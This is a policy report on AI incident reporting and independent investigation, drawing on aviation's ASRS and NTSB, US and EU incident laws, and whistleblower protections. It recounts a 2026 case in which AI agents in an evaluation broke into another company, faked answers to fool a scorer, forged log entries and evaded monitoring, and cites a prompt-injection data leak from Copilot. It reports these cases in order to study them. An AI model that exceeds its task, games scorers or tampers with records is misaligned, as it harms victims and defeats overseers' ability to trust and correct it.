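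A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a company's automatic filters may not be able to tell the difference. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so the company would not be choosing its own critics. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend. Vetting would probably keep out more criminals, but it might also exclude journalists and researchers who don't belong to a recognised institution.

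A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. OpenAI could promise not to sue a researcher who tests ChatGPT, but it could not give that researcher permission to examine servers that OpenAI's agents had broken into at another organisation.

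## Reporting errors outside the responsible team

A researcher or employee who finds a fault in an AI system has to tell someone who will act on it. The obvious choice is usually whoever built or runs the system, but they may have reasons to do little about it.

Suppose an employee at the invoice company reports that the agent has paid a supplier twice. Whether the report leads to action depends on who may file one, who receives it, who may close the case, and who learns the outcome.

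### How a report comes to nothing

If reports go only to the team that runs the agent, that team can leave one unanswered and nobody else will know about it. A separate risk office could receive the reports instead. But if the agent's team can still close cases, it may write "supplier sent the invoice twice" and mark the case as resolved. That explanation may be true, but the agent was supposed to catch duplicates.

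The company might also let only the agent's team see how a case ended. The employee and the risk office then can't challenge the explanation, because they haven't read it. The employee assumes that someone fixed the problem, and the risk office assumes that the employee was satisfied.

This can happen even when everyone on the team is honest. People who built an agent expect it to work, and a supplier's mistake is a more comfortable explanation than a fault in the agent. OpenAI's on-call staff may well have acted in good faith when they investigated the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue.

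A company can also miss reports by limiting who may file them. A supplier that is paid twice may notice before any employee does, but can't use a form on the company's internal network.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In the 1970s, American aviation began sending error reports to an organisation with no power over the people who filed them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's.

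The FAA, the aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots distrusted it because they would be reporting their mistakes to the agency that enforced the rules and could suspend their licences. Many reports would also have been about errors by air traffic controllers, whom the FAA employs, or about the FAA's own procedures.

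In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA understood aviation but could not fine a pilot or take away a licence. The FAA still pays for the system, so NASA's independence here comes from its control of the reports.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. The report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and can phone the reporter with questions. They then send the strip back as dated proof of filing and keep no copy. They also remove the names of people and airlines and make dates and times less precise before the report enters a public database, and the FAA never sees the original.

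The immunity is limited. The FAA can't use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, but if it learns of the same mistake from radar or another witness, it can still record a violation. It will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional, they had no violation in the previous five years, and they reported to NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

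Accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so a pilot can't escape responsibility for a crash by filing a form. The immunity also does not apply if the event shows that the pilot is not competent to fly.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. Suppose pilots make 200 errors at a confusing runway in one year and report 10% of them. The next year a newsletter mentions the runway, so pilots take more care and make 120 errors, but they report half of them. Reports rise from 20 to 60 while errors fall by 40%. NASA also doesn't verify most of what people report. The reports can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but someone else has to measure how common it is.

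ASRS is also better at receiving reports than at following up on them. NASA can alert the FAA or an airport to a hazard but can't order anyone to fix it. Because NASA no longer knows who filed a report, it can't write to the reporter about the outcome. Reporters rely on its monthly newsletter and the database instead.

Reports would be harder to anonymise in an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Removing an airline's name from a report about a confusing runway usually hides the airline, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a report of a thousand agents sharing a message board would immediately identify OpenAI. ASRS protects individuals, while the FAA has a separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations. A law that gave immunity to an AI developer would therefore resemble the airline programme more than the one that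 persuaded pilots to report.

### The rules on AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union all direct reports of serious AI incidents to a public authority. The table summarises their rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident", usually involving death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents; general law for others |
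| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency for imminent danger | General whistleblower law only |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU whistleblower directive |
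| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | EU whistleblower directive |

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

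The reports can be short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can seek it.

New York gives developers much less time, 72 hours, and the period begins earlier. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, it begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by prolonging its inquiry. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and the new office can make rules requiring more information after an incident.

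The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI hiring tool that illegally rejects applicants because of their race could qualify even if nobody is injured. For the largest general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. For high-risk systems, the provider reports to the national authority, and a deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. These duties will not take effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems do.

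### The breach that fell below the threshold

The Hugging Face breach was the first major test of California's law. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

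Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the category for deception. OpenAI's agents had got around their restrictions, but when the paper was written in July, it wasn't clear that the agents had tried to hide this. The exemption for tests arguably did not apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was showing a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

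METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. But the developer would still have to judge whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that such a rule requires a company to know whether the risk increased before it reports, although the report is supposed to help the state find that out. The rule also lets the company at fault decide first whether to report. If OpenAI had concluded that the attack was not reportable and kept quiet, California would have had no facts with which to dispute that conclusion.

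The legislature chose this threshold deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A low threshold would have burdened companies, but New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition, so all three states would probably miss a similar attack.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, and wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This description fits the Hugging Face attack well and would be a clearer reporting trigger than "materially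 increased catastrophic risk". But monitoring alone would not be enough, because the company could still keep the results to itself.

Even when a developer does report, California's law doesn't specify how the case should end. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law doesn't give it the power to order a repair. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual summary without company names. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but others could repeat the same mistake because they can't see the details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

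### Routes for people outside the company

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's law provides for a similar channel. But California's office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell the reporter the outcome. The threshold is the same for everyone, so someone whose chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice would have to show that the case fits one of the four categories, and would rarely have the records to do so.

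The EU's complaint route is wider because anyone who believes an AI system has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority without proving a serious incident. The authority considers the complaint but doesn't have to act on each one. A person who thinks an algorithm wrongly refused them a loan will usually start with the bank, and in many countries can then go to an ombudsman or a data protection regulator. These bodies have dealt with such complaints for years, but none automatically tells the company that built the model.

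Organisations that suffer an attack have better evidence, but may not know whose agents caused it. GovAI therefore wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. If an agent's requests carried a reliable label, a website's owner could report suspicious activity directly to the developer and to a regulator, instead of waiting for the developer to search its own logs. The label would have to be hard to remove, because an agent trying to hide might try to remove it.

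Researchers often find flaws before anyone suffers harm. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lacks the disclosure system that software security has built over decades. A researcher who finds a weakness in one model may tell only that model's developer, even though other companies' models often share it. Some researchers tell nobody because they fear legal trouble, and others post the flaw on social media before anyone has fixed it.

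Under one proposal, researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that a developer could reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. The form would record the version of the system, what the researcher did, which policy the result violates and who might be affected. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including bias, privacy leaks and security holes, and would grant researchers a legal safe harbour. A coordination centre would then pass each report to every developer and deployer that might have the same flaw, and would help decide when to publish.

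The centre is the most useful part of the plan here, because a developer could no longer end the matter by ignoring an email. It would also be a valuable target for hackers, since it would hold details of many unrepaired flaws. Developers already have a limited version of this sharing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others can tell each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much they use it, and it doesn't include users or outside researchers.

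### Protection for employees

Insiders often know of an error before anyone else, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it shows that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. If the employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

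SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. That law may not help if the behaviour is dangerous but legal. An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments left too few people covered.

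Protection also depends on who receives the report. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. This internal channel is better than California's public portal at telling employees the outcome of their reports. However, the law doesn't specify who inside the company must investigate, so the company could assign the case to the team at fault.

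New York's final law leaves out the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there also depend on the state's general law. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader than either. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and an authority that receives a report must normally give feedback within three months. But an OpenAI employee in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

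### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. All three had publicly expressed concern about the direction of AI development. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members.

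The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

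OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it normally keeps employment matters private. It also agreed with the letter's main requests, which were to let outside assessors into the company, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and preserve open discussion with outside researchers.

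The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employer can have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, and an employee can raise valid concerns and still mishandle confidential material. But OpenAI investigated the matter itself and, as far as is known, has not shown its evidence to an independent reviewer. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi mostly sides with the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes between OpenAI and departing staff, but accepts that OpenAI may have had reasons it could not make public.

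The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Someone who works with an outside assessor now knows that the contact may get them fired, but not which messages would cross the line. The letter therefore also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect the company too, since a later breach would be easier to prove. SB 53 would not protect such messages, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include an assessor like METR, even one that OpenAI has invited in.

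### Near misses, internal use and safe harbour

GovAI's policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, appeared on 18 September 2026 and recommends widening the reporting laws in several ways. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, and would have to include events during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also calls for pilot safe harbour schemes for companies that report early and candidly. (It makes further recommendations on preserving data and on independent investigations, which the next section takes up.)

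The argument for reporting near misses is that they happen before the harm. If OpenAI had been required to report in May that its agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, a regulator would have had about six weeks to ask questions before the attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. The recommendation on internal use is also persuasive, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released.

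The main drawback is the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies file 20,000 reports a year and 20 of them describe something serious. A state office has two analysts, who each have 1,600 hours a year and need half an hour per report. They can read 6,400 reports, so if they work in order of arrival, they will reach about six of the 20 serious cases. A first check of two minutes per report would take about 670 hours and leave time to read about 5,000 reports properly. This works only if the analysts can recognise a serious case in two minutes, and a company that wanted to hide one could describe it as routine.

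Over-reporting to a regulator also takes staff away from fixing the problem, and a company may look less hard for faults if every fault it finds creates paperwork. To limit these effects, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice at first and the details after the emergency, and report less urgent events periodically or in anonymous totals.

Another option is to require reports of only the most serious incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal under which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report near misses. That would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but it would probably leave out the Hugging Face attack. A better rule would require an individual report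 whenever an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, whatever the damage, and let companies report only totals for minor events that stay inside the company.

Safe harbour needs limits like those of ASRS. If a company could avoid any penalty by filing a report, it might ignore warnings for months and report only when a journalist called. A law could instead protect only companies that report within a few days of the first warning, keep their records and have not acted deliberately. It could also leave victims free to sue. Nobody knows whether such protection would make AI companies more candid, so GovAI's suggestion to begin with a pilot is sensible.

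GovAI also wants regulators to check that developers make the repairs they promise and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. This may matter more than a lower threshold, since even 20,000 reports would only add to a regulator's records if it followed up none of them.

### A reporting procedure for a deployer

A company that uses AI can separate these roles without waiting for new laws. The procedure below would suit the invoice company. A case officer from internal audit or risk management runs the procedure, and must not work for anyone responsible for the agent. A business too small to have such a person could pay its outside accountant to do the job.

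1. Employees, contractors, suppliers and customers may all file a report. They say what happened, when, and whether it is still happening. They don't need to know the cause or give their name.
2. People report near misses too. Independent Australia gives the example of a customer-service worker who catches invented advice before it reaches a vulnerable person. Here, it might be a clerk who stops a payment to the wrong account.
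3. The case officer receives every report, gives it a number and confirms receipt within one working day. Anonymous reporters can use the number to follow the case.
4. If the agent may still be causing harm, the case officer can pause it without the responsible team's consent.
5. On the same day, the case officer checks whether the company must inform the agent's provider, a regulator, the police or the people affected.
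6. The responsible team receives the facts but not the reporter's name. Within five working days it supplies the logs, the agent's version and settings, and its own explanation. It can't edit the report, lower its severity or close the case.
7. If the team misses the deadline, the case officer tells the board's audit committee. The case stays open.
8. The case officer and a manager from another department close the case together and write down why. If the team says it has fixed the fault, someone outside the team repeats the original test first.
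9. The reporter and anyone who lost money learn the result and the reasons. The reporter has 30 days to ask the audit committee to reopen the case.
10. The case officer may group minor reports of the same fault into one case but must keep count of them. The audit committee sees the full list every quarter and rechecks a few closed cases at random.
11. For a year after a report, nobody may dismiss or discipline the reporter without the audit committee's approval.

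## Investigating an incident independently

Through a reporting procedure, someone outside the responsible team can learn of a fault, but they still have to find out why it happened. The people who built or run the system usually know it best, but one of their own decisions may have caused the fault. Independent investigators need these people's knowledge but can't let them decide the findings.

### The order of the work

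An investigation has roughly six steps. The table shows what the developer should contribute to each and what it should leave to others. If the incident happened at a company that only uses the AI, the same limits apply to that company.

| Step | The developer must supply | The developer must not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the records | Copies of logs, prompts, settings, staff messages and the model itself | Which records are worth keeping |
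| Fix the scope | A list of systems, dates and earlier warnings that may matter | Which questions or dates to leave out |
| Reconstruct events | Staff who can explain the records | Whose version the investigator accepts |
| Establish causes | Training records, and access to the model for experiments | Which explanation counts as the cause |
| Publish | Corrections of fact and a list of genuine secrets | Whether criticism appears, or whether readers learn of a redaction |
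| Check the remedy | Proof of the change and access for a new test | Whether to close the case |

Securing the records can conflict with stopping the damage. On 20 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and they wiped machines the agents had compromised. Such work can't wait, but wiping a machine destroys the evidence on it unless somebody copies the disk first.

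A narrow scope can produce an accurate but misleading report. If the invoice company lets an investigator look only at March, but someone switched off a safeguard in February, the investigator may describe every wrong payment without learning why the errors began. Investigators therefore need the right to widen the scope when the evidence points outside it.

An investigator often needs more than the agent's log to establish the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Testers hid instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. An investigator with only a list of the agent's actions might conclude that the agent had leaked the data unprompted. An investigator who also had the email and a working copy of the system could repeat the event without the hidden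 instructions and see whether the leak still happened.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

People who want an independent investigator for AI often cite the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. When the board opened in 1967, it relied on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules and air traffic controllers the board often had to examine. Congress decided in 1974 that an agency could investigate accidents properly only if it was entirely separate from other agencies, and the NTSB left the department in 1975.

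A recent crash shows why the board's separation from the transport department matters. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026), the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and for failing to act on data and recommendations. An investigator inside the department would have had to publish these findings about a sister agency.

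The NTSB can enter an accident site, take wreckage and flight recorders for testing, and subpoena documents and testimony. Its independence is limited because the president nominates its five members and can try to remove them. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued over his dismissal.

The board can't order anyone to fix what it finds. Since 2008 it has recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026). Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that a bill requiring the equipment would have prevented the Washington collision if it had been law. That bill fell one vote short in the House of Representatives. The House later passed its own version,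 and in late July 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating.

The NTSB has no power to write safety rules because, if it did, it would sooner or later have to investigate a crash that one of its own rules had helped to cause. Instead, the law requires the transport secretary to answer each of its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

### The manufacturer's engineers in the inquiry

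The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and can't keep an expert on every aircraft. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to lend specialists to an inquiry. The FAA takes part by right. The specialists work under an NTSB investigator, examine the wreckage and help establish the facts. They may propose conclusions, but the board alone determines the probable cause. The NTSB doesn't allow the parties to send lawyers or insurers.

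The manufacturer's engineers can recognise a damaged part in minutes, and if they see a dangerous defect, their company can warn other airlines before the inquiry ends. An investigator who excluded them would work more slowly and might misunderstand the design.

An aircraft manufacturer may face huge claims for damages after a crash, and its engineers help the NTSB gather the facts those claims depend on. They could steer colleagues towards a pilot's mistake and away from a design fault without lying. The victims' families can't be parties to the investigation, so they have no expert taking part who could object. The research organisation RAND studied this system for the NTSB in the late 1990s and recommended using more outside experts.

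The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. When an American Airlines jet ran off a runway in Wyoming in December 2010, the airline's technicians downloaded data from the flight recorder before handing it over, and the board removed the airline from the inquiry. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot software because Tesla had published details before the board had checked them. (Tesla said it had already chosen to leave.)

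The compromise is defensible mainly because the NTSB doesn't depend on the parties' goodwill. It can exclude a manufacturer and still demand the manufacturer's records. An AI investigator would need developers' engineers even more, since few outsiders understand how a company trains and runs its models. But without the power to demand records, it would have to accept the developer's conditions.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

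After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outsiders to study the agents' conduct, and they agreed on terms on 29 July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. (This was separate from METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer.)

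The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test had contributed, and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs, or study how training had produced the behaviour.

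OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that a simple search had identified as using the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They also had the board's contents (more than 70,000 messages and files) and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

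About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The test required many of them to exploit a weakness that could not be exploited. These agents soon worked out how to fake a correct answer but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. The attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often to help the group.

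At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Some agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but they could not rule out better forgeries. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

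OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text indicates. The private version had more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR also admits that its worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but this worry resembles an auditor's fear of losing a client, even though METR took no fee.

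Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of the inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time, and asked for "NTSB-level access" instead. Another thought it far better than having only OpenAI's account. Both have a point, because the investigators learned things that no outsider could have learned otherwise, but OpenAI had chosen the questions. In an NTSB inquiry, the investigator sets the terms on which the manufacturer takes part.

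### Investigators who rely on AI

The three investigators could not have read the evidence themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 65,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work, to read them all.

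The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR warns that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it.

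The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI then suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

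GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity. The analysts therefore ran on the same model as some of the agents they were investigating, and could have the same blind spots. METR did not catch the analysts lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

Using another company's model would have removed this conflict, although models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a rival. The investigators could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

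Random checks by hand, like those suggested earlier for unflagged invoices, could also show how much the AI misses. METR found that its AI search for false entries had missed those made by the agent that started the message board, so the count of 96 transcripts is a minimum.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August 2026, the same day as METR's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths in the table.

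| | METR and Redwood's inquiry | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | April to July |
| Main subject | What the agents did together, and why | How the intrusion happened, and OpenAI's response |
| Earlier warnings | Mostly outside the agreed scope | The signs in May, June and early July |
| Damage to OpenAI's own systems | Outside the agreed scope | Included |
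| Repairs | Outside the agreed scope | Security, monitoring, model behaviour and incident response |

OpenAI's report is more revealing on several points. It discloses that staff let the test continue after the June alert, and that agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation might have omitted these facts. But the public has no independent findings on these subjects to compare with OpenAI's account.

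OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate its main findings. The experts were assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so their role was closer to advising a client than to investigating independently.

Where the two reports agree, they only partly confirm each other, because METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI used METR's findings in its own analysis. METR reached its conclusions without seeing OpenAI's report, so its judgement was somewhat independent, but its evidence was much less so.

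The repairs most need an outside check. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but a separate pilot by METR and Redwood had found a flaw that could hide agents' actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An outsider could test the claim by running the current monitoring on the July transcripts, and then on versions altered to make the agents' intentions less obvious.

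### Who could have altered the records

One reason to ask where a record comes from is that some agents tamper with their own transcripts. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish four levels of evidence by the kinds of tampering each can reveal.

| Record | The agent edits its account | The operator or provider rewrites the log later | The provider invents entries before sealing them | Someone compromises the verifying hardware |
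|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own account | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The operator's logs | Revealed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Logs sealed and witnessed by outsiders | Revealed | Revealed | Hidden | Hidden |
| Records from verified hardware | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Hidden |

If the invoice agent writes a monthly summary of its own work, an investigator can't tell from the summary what the agent left out. The operator's log is better, because separate software records each payment as it happens. But anyone with control of the log can change it later.

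To seal a log, a program calculates a fingerprint of each entry, a short string that changes if any character of the entry changes. It combines the day's fingerprints into one and sends that to an outside witness. If the operator later alters a payment in the log, the recalculated fingerprint no longer matches the witness's copy. The witness never has to see the payments, so the company can keep them confidential.

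Sealing can't show that an entry was true when it was sealed. An operator could invent a payment at 11 p.m. and seal it at midnight. Verified hardware makes this harder. The processor measures the running code and signs the result, which an investigator compares with the published fingerprint of the approved code. The investigator can then confirm that the approved program produced the record, unless someone has broken the hardware's protections.

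The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in the scheme. The operator's logs reveal an agent's edits only if the agent can't reach the software that produces the logs, and some of OpenAI's agents reached it. Sealing would not have helped with their forgeries, because it would have preserved the false output. Verified hardware might have exposed the change, but only if it also covered the software that ran the agents' commands and kept checking after start-up.

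When the evidence is copied also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to its server by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents significantly altered the board's contents but can't rule it out. Daily fingerprints of the board, held by an outsider, would have shown whether anyone changed the earlier messages.

### A genuine record of half the events

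An unaltered record may still leave out the part that matters. The verification company described earlier excluded 82 possibly incomplete readings, 74 of which had stopped exactly at its tool's size limit. The other eight arrived compressed, and the tool cut them off at the limit before unpacking them. Unpacking made them larger than the limit, so a search for files of exactly that size would have missed them.

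The company also found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between two readings. In 294 of them, the number of bytes was the same, so a check that compared only page lengths would have missed almost 99% of the changes. For example, changing the amount on an invoice from $1,000 to $9,000 does not alter its length.

Better sealing would not have prevented either problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to come with a statement of coverage, which would include whether the reading finished, which group of items it came from, and what it excludes and why. Without this statement, an investigator may draw conclusions only about what the record contains.

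METR's report comes close to this standard. It explains how OpenAI selected the transcripts, estimates that they contain just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and lists other places where agents exchanged messages. Many transcripts had gaps because the agents' virtual computers had reset and erased recent activity. Readers can therefore see that the report is strong evidence about the main message board but weaker evidence about what the agents did elsewhere.

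### What the victims' records add

An organisation that suffers an attack has records that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's matched on the stolen logins, and also on two things Hugging Face had found in its own investigation: the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files. Two organisations with different interests had traced the same attack, one from the developer's records and the other from the victim's, which is stronger evidence than two reports based on OpenAI's logs.

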